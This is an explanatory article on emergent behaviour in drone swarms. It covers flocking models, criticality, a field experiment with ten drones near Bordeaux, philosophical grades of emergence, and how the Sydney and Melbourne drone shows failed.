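# Emergent behaviour in drone swarms, and whether it offers a route to autonomous intelligence

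## What is a drone swarm, and why might a group have abilities its members lack?

A drone is an aircraft that flies with no pilot on board, and a drone swarm is a group of drones that people operate as one unit. In a light-show swarm, every drone follows a flight path that a designer drew up beforehand. In a decentralised swarm, each drone chooses its own actions from local information, with no leader or central planner, yet the group may still travel in formation or scatter from an intruder. Scientists call this emergence, which means that the members' interactions produce a pattern or ability in the group that nobody wrote into any single member.

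### Inside one drone

The most common drone design is the quadcopter, which has four propellers, two turning clockwise and two counterclockwise. Its flight controller is a circuit board that calculates the aircraft's tilt from gyroscope and accelerometer readings and changes the speed of each motor to correct the tilt. *Design of Autonomous Drones* (Bosio and Mueller, 2026) describes these calculations as very frequent but usually simple. A GPS receiver provides the drone's position. Cameras and LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances, produce far more data and typically need a second, more powerful onboard computer.

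The drone's parts run at very different speeds. On the Crazyflie, a 27-gram quadcopter that many laboratories use, the flight controller corrects the tilt 500 times a second. A neural network that steers such a drone by camera processes only 6 to 18 images a second, according to *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (Zango and Lan, 2026). The controller therefore has to correct the tilt about 30 to 80 times between images, and the camera software can only set a target speed or angle for it to follow.

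To fly in a group, a drone also needs to locate its neighbours and exchange messages with them. Coppola, McGuire and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Survey on Swarming With Micro Air Vehicles* that the choice of sensor limits what the group can do. Drones that find each other by camera must keep their neighbours in view. Radio ranging works in every direction, but it can fail to determine a neighbour's position when two drones fly in parallel. Drones often broadcast messages, such as their position and speed, to any drone in range. The receivers don't acknowledge these broadcasts, so the sender cannot directly tell whether they arrived. A drone's local information is therefore what its own sensors measure plus what nearby drones transmit.

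### Who steers the group

One person can fly one drone by hand, correcting its drift by eye, but can't control anywhere near a hundred this way. An operator can instead steer a few drones and let the rest respond to them. In *Reflections on the future of swarm robotics*, Dorigo, Theraulaz and Trianni (2020) base this option on findings that a committed minority can determine what a whole group does.

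Under central control, a ground computer collects all the information and decides what every drone does, either before take-off or during the flight. The Crazyswarm system flew 49 small quadcopters this way indoors. Motion-capture equipment tracked them, and one computer planned their paths and broadcast their targets. This allowed the drones to be very simple, but the radio delay grew in proportion to their number, reaching about 26 milliseconds at 49. A failure of the computer would also have disabled the whole group.

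Under decentralised control, the operator gives the drones only a briefing that covers the area, a preferred speed and what to look for, and the drones settle their routes among themselves in flight. Gábor Vásárhelyi, a physicist in Budapest whose team has flown 50 to 100 quadcopters this way, said in ABC News' *Data on animal movements help Hungarian researchers create a swarm* that the ground station is dispensable after the briefing. Vásárhelyi, who also runs a company that builds centrally controlled drone shows, writes in *Drone swarms* (2026) that the resulting routes make sense locally but are not the best for the group, that operators find them harder to predict, and that safety is much harder to guarantee formally. He expects most practical systems to combine central and decentralised control.

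In a swarm with decentralised control, each drone chooses its own actions, but it may still rely on satellites or wall-mounted motion-capture cameras for its position. Coppola and colleagues therefore treat control and sensing as separate questions.

### Ants, starlings and pooled errors

Longhorn crazy ants carry large pieces of food home together. When gravel-sized obstacles litter the route, some of the ants that are not carrying at that moment go ahead and clear it. *Ants engaged in cooperative food transport show anticipatory and nest-oriented clearing* reports experiments with beads in which the clearing significantly shortened the journey and the ants tended to remove the beads most likely to get in the load's way. A fresh scent mark that another ant has left close by triggers the clearing, and an ant that has started has a 25% chance of continuing without further information. On this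 account, no ant needs a plan of the route, even though the clearing looks like foresight. In earlier work on the same species, *Ant collective cognition allows for efficient navigation through disordered environments* (Gelblum, Fonio and colleagues, 2020) found that ants moving a load through scattered obstacles use their numbers to sense only moderately further than one ant could.

Starlings are the more familiar example. Hundreds of thousands of them gather over Brighton's piers on winter evenings and form shapes that stretch and fold. The programmer Craig Reynolds, who simulated such flocks in the 1980s, recalls in Ingenia's *Engineering swarm robotics* that a flock seemed too complicated when viewed from outside, but much less so when he considered one bird, which only has to make small adjustments in response to its nearest neighbours. The flock has no leader, and no bird knows what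 the whole flock is doing.

The starlings produce a pattern, while the ants' interaction helps them do a job better than they would without it. The difference matters for machines because a group can show emergent patterns and still be unable to do anything useful.

One way for a group to gain a real ability is to pool its members' information. Biologists often explain the better decisions of larger animal groups like this, according to *Collective route memories emerge through differential forgetting of navigational information*, and one version has the name "many-wrongs principle". Suppose that each of *n* animals, or drones, estimates a direction with a typical error σ, and that the errors are independent. The average of their estimates then has a typical error of only σ/√*n*: ten drones that are each about 10 degrees out will together be about 3 degrees out. Independence does all the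 work here. If the errors have a correlation ρ, because one magnetic disturbance has thrown off every compass, say, the error of the average is

σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

With ρ at one half, the ten drones are still 7.4 degrees out, and no number of extra drones brings the figure below 7.1.

A group can also spread a discovery among its members. Dorigo and Heinrich (2026), in *When drones learn from each other*, imagine a swarm searching a partly collapsed building, where one drone finds a safe corridor. The drone can radio its neighbours, but this may saturate the network if many drones transmit at once. The neighbours can instead infer the discovery from its movements, which requires little communication but is ambiguous. The drone can also mark the corridor on a shared map, but the map goes out of date. With any of these methods, the drones must copy each other enough for the discovery to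 spread, but not so readily that they risk all following the same mistake, which is the correlated case of the formula above. The paper opens with a fleet that maps a disaster zone and divides the work by itself, but Dorigo and Heinrich call this picture "still idealised" and say that present swarms cannot yet adapt so fluidly in real-world conditions.

### One drone's autonomy and the group's

Autonomous intelligence means the ability to pursue goals in unfamiliar situations without a human choosing the steps. A single drone can have some of it. It may hold its height in a gust, fly around a tree it has never encountered, or pick its own way to a destination. Flying fifty such drones together does not make the group autonomous. Dorigo and Heinrich observe that for most of the history of robotics, robots deployed together each carried out a separate plan.

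A group is autonomous to the extent that it divides up the work, revises the division when conditions change and keeps to the goal without a person or a ground computer arranging it. This usually requires more capable members. A drone in a centrally controlled light show can do little more than fly a preset route and light up on schedule, whereas a member of a decentralised swarm has to avoid collisions and handle its own emergencies because no central controller does so for it.

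Decentralised control does not amount to intelligence either. Dauchot (2026), in *From control to collective intelligence*, points out that the rules of behaviour "remain fixed by design" whether commands come from above or drones negotiate locally. The larger step, in Dauchot's view, would be a group that changes its own rules through experience.

### Where the idea came from

Gerardo Beni and Jing Wang introduced the phrase "swarm intelligence" in 1989, at a workshop in Tuscany on robots and biological systems. Their subject was the "cellular robotic system", a collection of unsynchronised and individually unintelligent robots that cooperate on a common task. They defined intelligence through unpredictability, and argued that a system shows a different form of intelligence if it creates order in ways that nobody can feasibly compute or represent beforehand. This is a looser standard than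 autonomous intelligence, since a system can be unpredictable without pursuing any goal.

The phrase soon spread to computer programs, where methods modelled on insect colonies worked well on optimisation problems such as routing in telecommunications. Work on robots developed more slowly. The experiments of the early 1990s mostly tested stigmergy, indirect communication in which the trace of one agent's work prompts the next agent's work, as when termites build. The European Swarm-bots project of 2001 to 2005 had up to 20 ground robots that could grip one another and move as one body. Flying swarms became available for research only around 2016. Looking back in 2020, Dorigo and colleagues judged that swarm robotics still had no real-world application. They also found that simply running swarm algorithms on existing robots did not work, and that researchers often had to rethink sensing, control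 and the robots themselves.

### Practical reasons for using many drones

Most people who want a swarm have reasons that have little to do with emergence. One is that a group can search in parallel. Ten drones can cover a forest or a damaged building in roughly a tenth of the time one drone would need, though the gain shrinks once they start getting in each other's way. This is the safest argument for a swarm because it holds whether control is central or decentralised.

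Decentralised control also removes the single point of failure. Large groups need to tolerate faults, because if each of 100 drones has a 1% chance of failing on a flight, at least one will fail on 63% of flights. But adding more drones does not in itself make a swarm fault-tolerant. Coppola and colleagues cite work by Bjerknes and Winfield in which faulty robots could do more harm as the swarm grew, and a drone that fails in the air is liable to hit its neighbours. One of the field's main lessons, according to Dorigo and colleagues, is that designers have to carefully build in both fault tolerance and the ability to grow.

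In Vásárhelyi's experience, a drone in a decentralised swarm costs more than one that only follows commands, because it has to carry more sensing and computing equipment. This counts against the usual claim that small drones are cheap to lose.

The last attraction is that a swarm can grow without replanning. A central planner has more to calculate with every drone that joins, whereas drones that respond only to their neighbours avoid this extra work. In practice, this advantage has been hard to achieve. Zango and Lan give the example of 20 very small drones that saturate their standard radios by sharing map data. Vásárhelyi calls scaling one of the hardest problems of decentralised swarms, because interactions among many members can turn chaotic, and notes that centrally controlled systems already fly several thousand drones.

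### Why drones are a hard case

A ground robot that runs short of power stops. A quadcopter falls, and it spends most of its energy on not falling. Engineers speak of size, weight and power as a single constraint, since any change to one alters the others. *Improving Autonomous Nano-drones Performance via Automated End-to-End Optimization and Deployment of DNNs* (2026) sorts drones into four classes, and the computer shrinks with the airframe:

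| Class | Width | Weight | Total power | Computer on board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | about 50 cm | 1 kg or more | 100 W or more | desktop class |
| Micro | about 25 cm | about 0.5 kg | about 50 W | embedded computer |
| Nano | about 10 cm | tens of grams | about 5 W | microcontroller |
| Pico | about 2 cm | under 1 g | about 0.1 W | ultra-low-power chip |

The Crazyflie is a nano-class drone that flies for about seven minutes. Its motors use 95 to 96% of the energy, leaving between 100 and 300 milliwatts for sensing and computing. Its main processor has 192 kilobytes of memory. The graphics processors on larger drones draw more than 10 watts, which exceeds the Crazyflie's entire power budget.

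Adding hardware to a drone shortens its flight more through the hardware's weight than through the electricity it uses. For a given set of propellers, the power a drone needs to hover grows with its mass to the power 3/2, so an extra 4.4 grams on a 27-gram drone should cut its flight time by about a fifth. Zango and Lan's figures for a processor board of that weight agree closely. Flight time drops from about 440 seconds to 340, although the board adds only 1.5% to the power that the electronics consume. A bigger battery doesn't solve the problem, because beyond a certain size it takes more energy to lift than it supplies.

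The difficulty is greater for swarms, because smaller members sense less of their surroundings, and in a bigger group each member's information covers a smaller share of the whole. Still, a small computer can do more than one might expect from these figures. Scientific American described Bee-Nav, a navigation method modelled on honeybees. Its neural networks take up between 3.4 and 42.3 kilobytes, and it guided test drones home from as far as 600 metres away, in gusty wind and with sun glare in the camera.

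One small drone can carry very little, so it is attractive to look for further abilities in the interactions among many. In *The Rise of Intelligent Drone Swarms*, Theraulaz and Hattenberger (2026) hope that swarms may one day show forms of collective intelligence. A bolder hope is that swarms may lead to surprising advances in autonomy, including abilities that nobody designed into any of their members.

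## How do simple local rules make a flock?

Flocking is a good case for testing whether emergent behaviour could lead to autonomous intelligence, because its rules are short enough to write out in full and researchers have run them on real drones. The same rules can produce a tight flock or a loose crowd, depending on how strongly the members respond to each other.

### Reynolds' three rules

Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, animated a flock by programming a single simulated bird, which he called a "boid", and running many copies of it. This meant an animator no longer had to draw every bird's path by hand and redraw them all whenever the flock changed course. Each boid follows three rules, now usually known as separation, alignment and cohesion.

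Separation has the highest priority. A boid steers away from any flockmate that is too close, using only positions. Alignment uses only velocities, and the boid adjusts its speed and heading to match those of its neighbours. Boids that move alike stay about the same distance apart, so alignment makes collisions unlikely. Under cohesion, the boid steers towards the average position of its neighbours. Deep inside the flock, it has neighbours on every side, so their average position is close to its own and the pull is weak. At the edge, all its neighbours are on one side and the pull is strong. The flock can split to pass an obstacle because each boid steers towards its neighbours rather than the centre of the whole flock.

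These rules often conflict. Each one yields a desired acceleration, and in an early version Reynolds took a weighted average. This worked "pretty well" in ordinary flight, but when a boid flew towards an obstacle, two opposite accelerations could cancel out and leave it flying straight on. Averaging can fail even when nothing cancels. Among skyscrapers, it may be sensible to fly north along one street or east along another, but not northeast into a building. Reynolds therefore limited each boid's total acceleration and allocated it to the rules in order of priority. In an emergency, the boid uses all of it to avoid the collision and briefly ignores the rest of the flock.

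Reynolds found that the rules had to be local. He first made every boid steer towards the centre of the entire flock, but a widely scattered flock then converged on one point all at once, which no real flock does. The motion looked right only after he restricted each boid to its surroundings and made a neighbour's influence fall with the square of its distance. He concluded that flocking "depends upon a limited, localized view of the world". The boids flocked better with less information, although limited information is usually thought of as a handicap for a swarm.

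Reynolds conceded that the success of his simulations was hard to measure objectively. The simulations agreed with some statistics from real flocks and schools, and many viewers immediately recognised them as flocks. This is decent evidence that three local rules are enough to produce something like a flock, but much weaker evidence that starlings use the same rules.

A group can also satisfy Reynolds' rules without any local interaction. *Flocking behavior for dynamic and complex swarm structures* (Pita-Romero, Arias-Perez and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the rules as three limits: no drone may be too far from the centre of the formation, no two drones may be too close together, and no drone may move much relative to the formation. A rigid formation meets all three automatically. The team flew one with Crazyflie drones. A centralised system calculated every drone's position from one path for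 the whole group, so no drone had to react to any other.

### One rule and some noise

Reynolds' boids have many adjustable parts, so it is difficult to tell which of them creates the order. Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues, in *Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles* (1995), removed nearly everything. Their particles are points that move at constant speed on a flat square, where a particle that leaves by one edge comes back in at the opposite edge. Separation and cohesion are gone. At each time step, every particle takes the average heading of its neighbours and adds a random error:

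θ(t + 1) = ⟨θ(t)⟩ᵣ + Δθ

Here ⟨θ(t)⟩ᵣ is the average heading of all particles within a distance *r* of a given particle, including that particle, and Δθ is a random turn of at most η/2 to either side, where η is the noise. All the particles turn at the same moment, move a short distance forward, and repeat.

Vicsek and colleagues averaged the sines and cosines of the headings separately and took the direction that the two averages define, because averaging the angles directly can give the wrong direction. For example, the ordinary average of 350 and 10 degrees is 180 degrees, which is the opposite of the correct heading. With their method, the sines cancel and the cosines don't, which gives the correct heading of 0 degrees.

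The noise can represent different kinds of error. Aldana, Larralde and Vázquez (2009), in *On the Emergence of Collective Order in Swarming Systems*, distinguish a particle that misjudges its neighbours' direction from one that judges it correctly but moves in a different direction. A drone would make the first kind of error if it misread a neighbour's heading, and the second if a gust of wind pushed it off course. Vicsek and colleagues modelled only the second kind.

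### Polarisation

To say how ordered a group is, researchers draw an arrow of length 1 along each member's heading, add the arrows end to end, and divide the length of the total by the number of members. The result is the polarisation:

*P* = |**e**₁ + **e**₂ + … + **e**ₙ| / *N*

where **e**ᵢ is the arrow of member *i* and *N* is the size of the group. If all members head the same way, *P* is 1. If their headings cancel out, it is 0.

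In a group of four drones with headings of 0, 10, 350 and 180 degrees, the arrows contribute 1, 0.985, 0.985 and −1 along the 0-degree direction. Sideways, the second and third drones contribute 0.174 and −0.174, which cancel. The total arrow is therefore 1.97 long, and the polarisation *P* is 1.97/4, or about 0.49. If the fourth drone turns round to 0 degrees, the total rises to 3.97 and *P* to about 0.99. One drone flying the opposite way roughly halves the polarisation because its arrow cancels another drone's as well as not adding to the total.

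A small group can get a fairly high score by luck. Members with random headings have an average polarisation of roughly 0.5√(π/*N*), which is 0.28 for ten drones and 0.44 for four, so the 0.49 in the example is hardly better than chance. A highly organised group can also get a low score, because polarisation measures only agreement in direction. In milling, the members circle a common centre, so their headings cancel and *P* is close to 0.

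### Why order appears suddenly

Vicsek's particles end up moving in one direction when there is little noise, but never do when there is a lot. Aldana and colleagues show 2,000 particles all travelling together when the random turns are at most 18 degrees to either side, and moving with unrelated headings when the turns can reach 144 degrees. The outcome also depends on density. When Vicsek and colleagues ran 300 particles with very little noise on a large square, they got several small groups, each travelling in its own direction, because the groups were too far apart to influence each other. On a much smaller square, the same number of particles with the same noise all moved together. *Interplay of sync and swarm* (2025), a review of such models, notes that for any given level of noise there is a critical density below which no overall order appears.

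The switch from disorder to order is sharp because alignment reinforces itself. If slightly more particles than average happen to be heading north, their neighbours include those headings in their averages and turn a little towards north, which increases the northern majority and turns more neighbours. Noise works against this by knocking particles off course. If it does so faster than the averaging can align others, the majority fades, but if it is a little slower, the majority grows until it includes nearly all the particles. A small change in the noise can therefore determine whether the particles align. Physicists call this a phase transition, by analogy with a magnet, whose atoms line up when it cools below a certain temperature.

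Nothing in the rule makes north more likely than any other direction. From a different random start, the particles may settle on southwest and hold that heading just as steadily.

Physicists have argued for decades about how sharp the transition is. Vicsek and colleagues found that order fades smoothly as the noise approaches its critical value. In 2004 Guillaume Grégoire and Hugues Chaté simulated larger systems and found a sudden jump instead. Aldana and colleagues still saw a smooth transition with about 131,000 slow-moving particles, and suspected that the jump was an artefact of the square's wrap-around edges. In *Phase Transitions and Criticality in the Collective Behavior of Animals*, Romanczuk and Daniels (2022) describe the later view that the jump is real but reliably visible only when the system is very large or its particles are fast. Denser patches align better, and near the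 transition they gather into bands that move through a sparse, disordered background.

This dispute matters less for drones than it may seem, because a true phase transition exists only in an infinitely large system, and a bucket of water comes much closer to that than ten quadcopters do. In a small group, the transition spreads over a range of settings called the critical region. Romanczuk and Daniels point out that the useful effects remain, since a finite group is still most sensitive in this region.

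### Why groups respond most strongly near the transition

When drones influence each other moderately, one drone's swerve to avoid something can spread through the group. If the influence is weak, the others don't follow, and if it is very strong, the drone's neighbours hold to the common heading and soon pull it back into line. At moderate influence, the group's overall alignment, called its polarisation, also drifts up and down by itself, because small chance majorities keep forming and dissolving. These fluctuations have the same cause as the group's responsiveness, so researchers can use them to estimate it. A common measure is *N* times the variance of the polarisation over time, where *N* is the number of drones.

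A chain of startled animals makes the arithmetic clearer. Suppose that each animal that flees causes, on average, *R* others to flee. In a large group, the first one sets off a total of

1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1/(1 − *R*)

animals, counting itself. This comes to 2 when *R* is 0.5, to 10 when it is 0.9, and to 100 when it is 0.99. At *R* = 1 the sum no longer has a limit, and the alarm can reach the whole group. One might expect an even larger *R* to be better still. But then one frightened fish can empty the school just as five would, so the size of the response says little about the size of the threat. Romanczuk and Daniels reproduce a simulation of fish in which the group was best at telling different numbers of initially startled members apart near the critical point, and worse on either side.

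The criticality hypothesis is that living groups do best near such a transition. One weakness is that a group that amplifies every signal also amplifies false alarms. Romanczuk and Daniels therefore put less weight on being exactly at the critical point than on being able to move towards or away from it. When predators are rare, for instance, most alarms are false and a school should be harder to startle. Klamser and Romanczuk (2021) also argue in *Collective predator evasion* that there is no general reason to expect evolution to tune unrelated animals for the good of a group they keep joining and leaving. Engineers don't face this problem, since they can choose every drone's settings for the benefit of the swarm.

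They do have to choose the right setting to bring a swarm to the border between order and disorder, though. Lei, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the criticality hypothesis using programmable swarm robots with Vicsek-like interactions*, tested up to 50 real robots and found that the group's response peaked near the transition when they reached it by changing the strength or range of alignment, but not when they reached it by changing the noise. This makes sense, because a swerve spreads through alignment, and extra noise only makes the swerve harder to pick out.

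### Ten drones near Bordeaux

Earlier outdoor flocks, including those of Vásárhelyi's team in Budapest, had shown that local rules can keep real drones together in wind. In *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms* (2025), Verdoucq, Trendafilov and colleagues, a team based in Toulouse, investigated whether such a swarm has distinct collective states with a critical region between them. They flew ten half-kilogram quadcopters near Bordeaux on two days in April 2025, in winds of 18 to 22 km/h with stronger gusts. The drones stayed within a virtual circle 50 metres wide, at heights of 5 to 15 metres. Satellite positioning, corrected by a ground station, located each one to within about 10 centimetres.

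The rules come from studies of rummy-nose tetras, small fish that swim in schools. Each drone responds to only two others at a time. Its controller calculates how strongly each neighbour would change its speed, climb and heading, and keeps the two with the greatest influence. It then adds up two main turning terms:

- The alignment term turns the drone towards the neighbour's heading. It grows with the sine of the difference between the two headings, so it vanishes when they already agree.
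- The attraction term turns the drone towards the neighbour itself. Below a distance of 6.5 metres it changes sign and turns the drone away, and the team relied on this reversal to prevent collisions within the swarm.

All three of Reynolds' rules are here, with cohesion and separation combined in one term. A number called a gain multiplies each term and sets its strength.

Each drone had its own controller program, which steered it through the ground station of Dronisos, the drone-show company that had adapted the aircraft. The program received positions and velocities from the station and sent back target positions. The decisions were decentralised in the sense that no program planned for the group, but the swarm depended on the station for information throughout. New positions arrived only once a second, while the controllers issued commands twice a second.

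Verdoucq and colleagues first varied the two gains in simulation and mapped the results in a phase diagram. On one side of the diagram, the drones stay together but point in different directions, which the team calls "swarming". On the other side, they fly in the same direction, which the team calls "schooling". The polarisation fluctuates most in a narrow band between the two. Doubling the simulated swarm from 10 drones to 20 also doubled the alignment gain at which the fluctuations peaked. A gain that makes 10 drones fly in the same direction may therefore not do so for 20, so adding drones may mean retuning them.

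For the flights, the team fixed the attraction gain at 0.5 and raised the alignment gain by 0.025 every 60 seconds. Polarisation rose with the alignment gain, as in the simulation, but the critical region ran from about 0.1 to 0.2 in the field, compared with about 0.05 to 0.075 in simulation. The real drones were still disordered at 0.075, so a designer who copied the critical setting from the simulator would have missed the critical region. Verdoucq and colleagues attributed the shift to differences between the model and the physical drones. Wind might account for part of it, since stronger alignment would be needed to overcome the extra disturbance, but the experiment did not separate the possible causes.

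One field measurement, at a gain of 0.175, broke the trend. The team attributes this to having little data and to the setting being close to the transition. This is plausible because polarisation varies widely near a transition, so an average over a short flight is least reliable there. The simulations included 100 five-minute runs at each setting, whereas the team repeated each field scenario at least twice. The flights are good evidence that real drones change from disorder to order as alignment increases, but much poorer evidence of where the critical region begins and ends.

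In another set of flights, the alignment gain alternated between 0.075 and 0.4. The drones took about 5 seconds to line up when the gain rose and about 15 seconds to fall out of line when it dropped. Strong alignment turns the drones towards each other's headings, but nothing turns them apart when it weakens, so disorder has to build up from small disturbances. An operator could therefore order a scattered swarm into formation quickly, but would have to wait longer for it to loosen.

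### The intruder trials

The team then sent an eleventh drone towards the centre of the swarm. In one run, with the alignment gain at 0.225, the intruder came from the front, and the swarm turned 180 degrees and briefly followed it. When the intruder came from the side, the drones lost some of their alignment and regained it after the intruder had passed. Both times the swarm recovered within 5 to 6 seconds. In another run the swarm split into an upper and a lower group as the intruder approached, then closed up again.

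Each drone had a rule for avoiding the intruder, with its own strength and range, but none for making the group turn round or split. The group's manoeuvre and its quick return to order emerged from the ten drones' separate evasions, combined with alignment and attraction.

It is less certain whether the critical region made the swarm better at this. Theraulaz and Hattenberger, two members of the team, describe a swarm near the transition as both stable and responsive. The simulations support this description. When the intruder attacked from the front, swarms in the critical region spread out more, recovered faster and had to change their overall heading less. The flight results are less clear. The 180-degree turn took place at a gain just above the critical region. The vertical split occurred in the disordered, critical and schooling states, and in all three the swarm closed up about 5 seconds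 after the intruder left, so the evidence for a faster recovery comes from the simulations. The critical swarm's response was still distinctive in flight, as its polarisation and vertical spread both rose sharply during the attack.

Verdoucq and colleagues also warn that a swarm in the critical region is more vulnerable to measurement errors and changes in its surroundings, and they recommend choosing the setting to suit the mission.

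### Who sets the gains, and the goals

Changing one number can turn a loose crowd of drones into a flock, but the effect also depends on the controller's other settings. The Toulouse model has 21 parameters, and the team held nearly all of them constant while it varied the two gains, so the phase diagram covers only a small part of what the controller could do.

Theraulaz and Hattenberger suggest that a future swarm could adjust its own gains, flying in a stable state on routine journeys and shifting towards the critical region when it meets a threat. In the experiment, a schedule changed the gains. To do this themselves, the drones would each need to estimate the state of the whole group, and a drone that responds to only two neighbours has little information about it. Romanczuk and Daniels describe the same problem in animals. One proposed solution comes from neuroscience, where a neuron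 becomes easier to trigger if it has been too quiet and harder if it has been too active, so the network drifts towards its critical point without any neuron detecting that point. This works only if each neuron's activity over time is representative of the whole network's, and if neurons adjust much more slowly than they fire. Both conditions probably fail in animal groups. Fish seem to use a simpler method. When they perceive more danger, they change how closely they swim together, which changes how strongly they influence each other and requires no knowledge of the whole school.

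Even a swarm that tuned itself in this way would only be choosing how to move together, and would still need a goal. Verdoucq and colleagues acknowledge that such simple rules limit the swarm's ability to represent complex goals, and suggest adding a higher layer of decision-making. Theraulaz and Hattenberger mention that future swarms may use memory, learning and prediction.

Reynolds ran into this limit in 1987. His three rules produced what he called "happy aimless flocking", but animators need to control where a flock goes and when. He therefore added a "migratory urge", a target that the animation script passed to every boid, and steered the flock by moving the target ahead of it. The Toulouse controller has a similar term for a desired direction, but the team left it switched off, and the ten drones flocked inside their circle until the batteries ran low.

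## What separates emergence from designed coordination?

The ten drones near Bordeaux turned round together, although none of them had a rule for making the group turn. Drones in a light show can make a turn that looks identical from the ground, but they do so because a designer drew it beforehand. Philosophers and engineers disagree about where the boundary between emergence and designed coordination lies.

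### Nominal, weak and strong emergence

In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, the philosopher Mark Bedau starts from the apparent contradiction that emergent things are supposed to depend on their parts but also be independent of them in some way. He separates three grades of emergence by the kind of independence involved.

Nominal emergence requires only that the whole has a kind of property that its parts cannot have. A cup of water is fluid, for example, though a single water molecule is not. A circle also qualifies, because the points that make it up have no shape. But anyone who knows that the points are all the same distance from a centre can immediately tell that they form a circle, so Bedau calls this property merely "resultant". A heart formed by drones in a light show is emergent only in this nominal sense.

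Weak emergence adds a condition about explanation. The parts and their interactions still determine everything the whole does, but the interactions are too complex for the result to be derived easily from the rules. In Bedau's version, the result can be derived only by simulating the system step by step. For example, one has to run Vicsek's model to find out which heading its particles will settle on. In a light show, by contrast, the flight plan already specifies the picture for each minute.

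Strong emergence requires the whole to have causal powers that its parts cannot explain even in principle. Consciousness is the usual candidate. Bedau sees no evidence that strong emergence plays any part in contemporary science, and writes that it "starts where scientific explanation ends". Nobody has had reason to invoke it for drone swarms. The Toulouse team's simulation contained only the individual drones and their rules, yet it produced the same change from disorder to order as the real flights.

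### Does one drone's motion depend on the others?

Vega and Nowzari (2025), in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, keep Bedau's three names but define them by how the members move. In nominal emergence, each member follows outside instructions or forces and takes no account of the rest:

ṗᵢ = fᵢ(pᵢ, uᵢ, t)

Here pᵢ is the state of member *i*, such as its position, ṗᵢ is how fast that state changes, uᵢ is the member's own control action and *t* is time. In weak emergence, the states of all the members, written *P*, take the place of pᵢ:

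ṗᵢ = fᵢ(*P*, uᵢ, t)

If one member moves, others now respond, and their responses may affect the first one in turn.

This test is easier to apply than Bedau's, and it sometimes gives a different answer. Suppose two drones fly along a line, and each corrects its distance from the other at 0.5 metres per second for every metre the gap is too wide or too narrow. If the target gap is 5 metres and they start 15 metres apart, the gap after *t* seconds is 5 + 10e⁻ᵗ metres, or about 5.5 metres after three seconds. Vega and Nowzari would call this weak emergence because each drone responds to the other. For Bedau it is merely resultant, because the formula gives the gap at any time without a simulation.

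The two accounts also differ over strong emergence. Vega and Nowzari agree that it cannot be reduced to the parts, but their formal condition for it is that objects and behaviours appear and disappear over time. A swarm in which some drones land to recharge while others take off could meet much of that condition without being mysterious.

### Six agents circling a centre

Vega and Nowzari illustrate their types with six agents that mill around a common centre. The agents are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1 and move at speed 1. Vega and Nowzari count a group as milling if its average speed is above zero and its "circliness" is zero. Circliness is the difference between the largest and smallest distances from the centre, divided by the smallest. The six agents meet both conditions, but at least four different mechanisms could be moving them.

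Things that move together could be parts of one rigid object, like the ducks on a merry-go-round. In that case only one object is moving, so there is no emergence.

They could also be separate objects that an outside force carries in a circle, as a whirlpool carries leaves. Each object's motion depends on its position in the current and would be the same without the other five, so this is nominal emergence.

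In the third case, every agent drives forward at constant speed and has a one-bit sensor that detects whether another agent is in a cone-shaped area ahead. If so, it turns one way at its maximum rate, and if not, it turns the other way. An agent on its own never detects another, so it drives in a small circle. When other agents are present, it sometimes detects one and turns outwards, which widens the circle. With a maximum turning rate of 2 radians per second, for example, an agent must turn inwards three quarters of the time and outwards one quarter to stay, on average, on a circle of radius 1. The rule does not mention a circle or a centre, and it produces this weakly emergent pattern only with suitable settings.

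In the last case, an engineer has programmed the agents to form a circle. One part of the controller drives each agent around a target point, and another maintains its angular distance from its neighbours. Vega and Nowzari classify this as weak emergence too, because the agents respond to each other. But they say it is not a swarm, because the agents have the information they need to make the circle deliberately.

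One way to tell the four cases apart would be to remove an agent. Vega and Nowzari did not run this test, but the likely results follow from how each ring works:

| What produces the ring | If one agent is removed | Emergence | A swarm, for Vega and Nowzari? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rigid object | Someone has to cut the object | None | No |
| An outside force | The other five continue and leave a gap | Nominal | No |
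| One-bit sensors | Agents that had detected it turn differently | Weak | Yes |
| A programmed circle | The others adjust their spacing around the same centre | Weak | No |

### Why film cannot settle the matter

Vega and Nowzari conclude that nobody could determine the type of emergence even from the complete path of every agent. The paths show where each agent went, but not what it sensed, what it remembered or which rule it followed.

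If someone recorded a decentralised swarm for ten minutes, loaded each drone's track back into it as a list of positions and times, and flew the group again in calm air, the second flight would look the same, although no drone would be responding to any other. Vega and Nowzari propose more generally that any behaviour produced by one type of emergence could also come from the type below. This is less convincing for the step down to the lowest type, because although a ring of six agents may turn out to be one rigid object, a flock that stretches and folds cannot.

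Film of a swarm being disturbed is better evidence. Vega and Nowzari point out that groups that look alike under controlled conditions can behave very differently when something perturbs them. The intruder drone in the Toulouse trials was one such disturbance. But a designer could have scripted both the intruder and the response, so a sceptical observer would want to choose when the disturbance happens or inspect the drones' programs.

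### How a light show works, and how one failed

On 25 May 2026, about 1,000 drones were forming a double helix over Cockle Bay during the Vivid Sydney festival when some began to drift out of place. SBS News' *The 'anomaly' that derailed Vivid Sydney's biggest-ever drone show* reports that 89 fell. Inavate's *Vivid Sydney drone show suspended after technical fault sends drones into harbour* (2026) reports that 83 landed in the water and six on a boardwalk. Nobody was hurt, and the festival replaced its remaining drone shows with fireworks.

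The best description of how such a show is controlled comes from the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's investigation of an earlier accident, in which a July 2023 show in Melbourne lost 427 of its 500 drones in a harbour. The ATSB's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025) describes how designers draw every drone's flight path in one program. The crew then loads the paths into the ground station (a laptop with a Wi-Fi network) and uploads to each drone its own list of timed positions and light colours.

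In flight, each drone follows its list independently. The Melbourne drones came within about 1.5 metres of each other and had no collision-avoidance sensors, so they were safe only if every drone was in the right place at the right time. As at Bordeaux, a ground station corrected the satellite positions, which reduced their error from several metres to centimetres.

SkyMagic, the British company that ran the Sydney show, gave an explanation that fits this design. It told SBS News that an "unforeseen change in the radio frequency" made some drones' positions less accurate, and that they responded with fail-safe landings. Those that reached the geofence, a virtual boundary around the show, shut down their motors and fell. *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work*, an article from June 2026, uses the accident to explain that an autonomous aircraft in an emergency needs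 to identify possible landing places, choose the one with the lowest risk and get there safely. The Melbourne drones' landing mode was much simpler and took them straight down from wherever they were.

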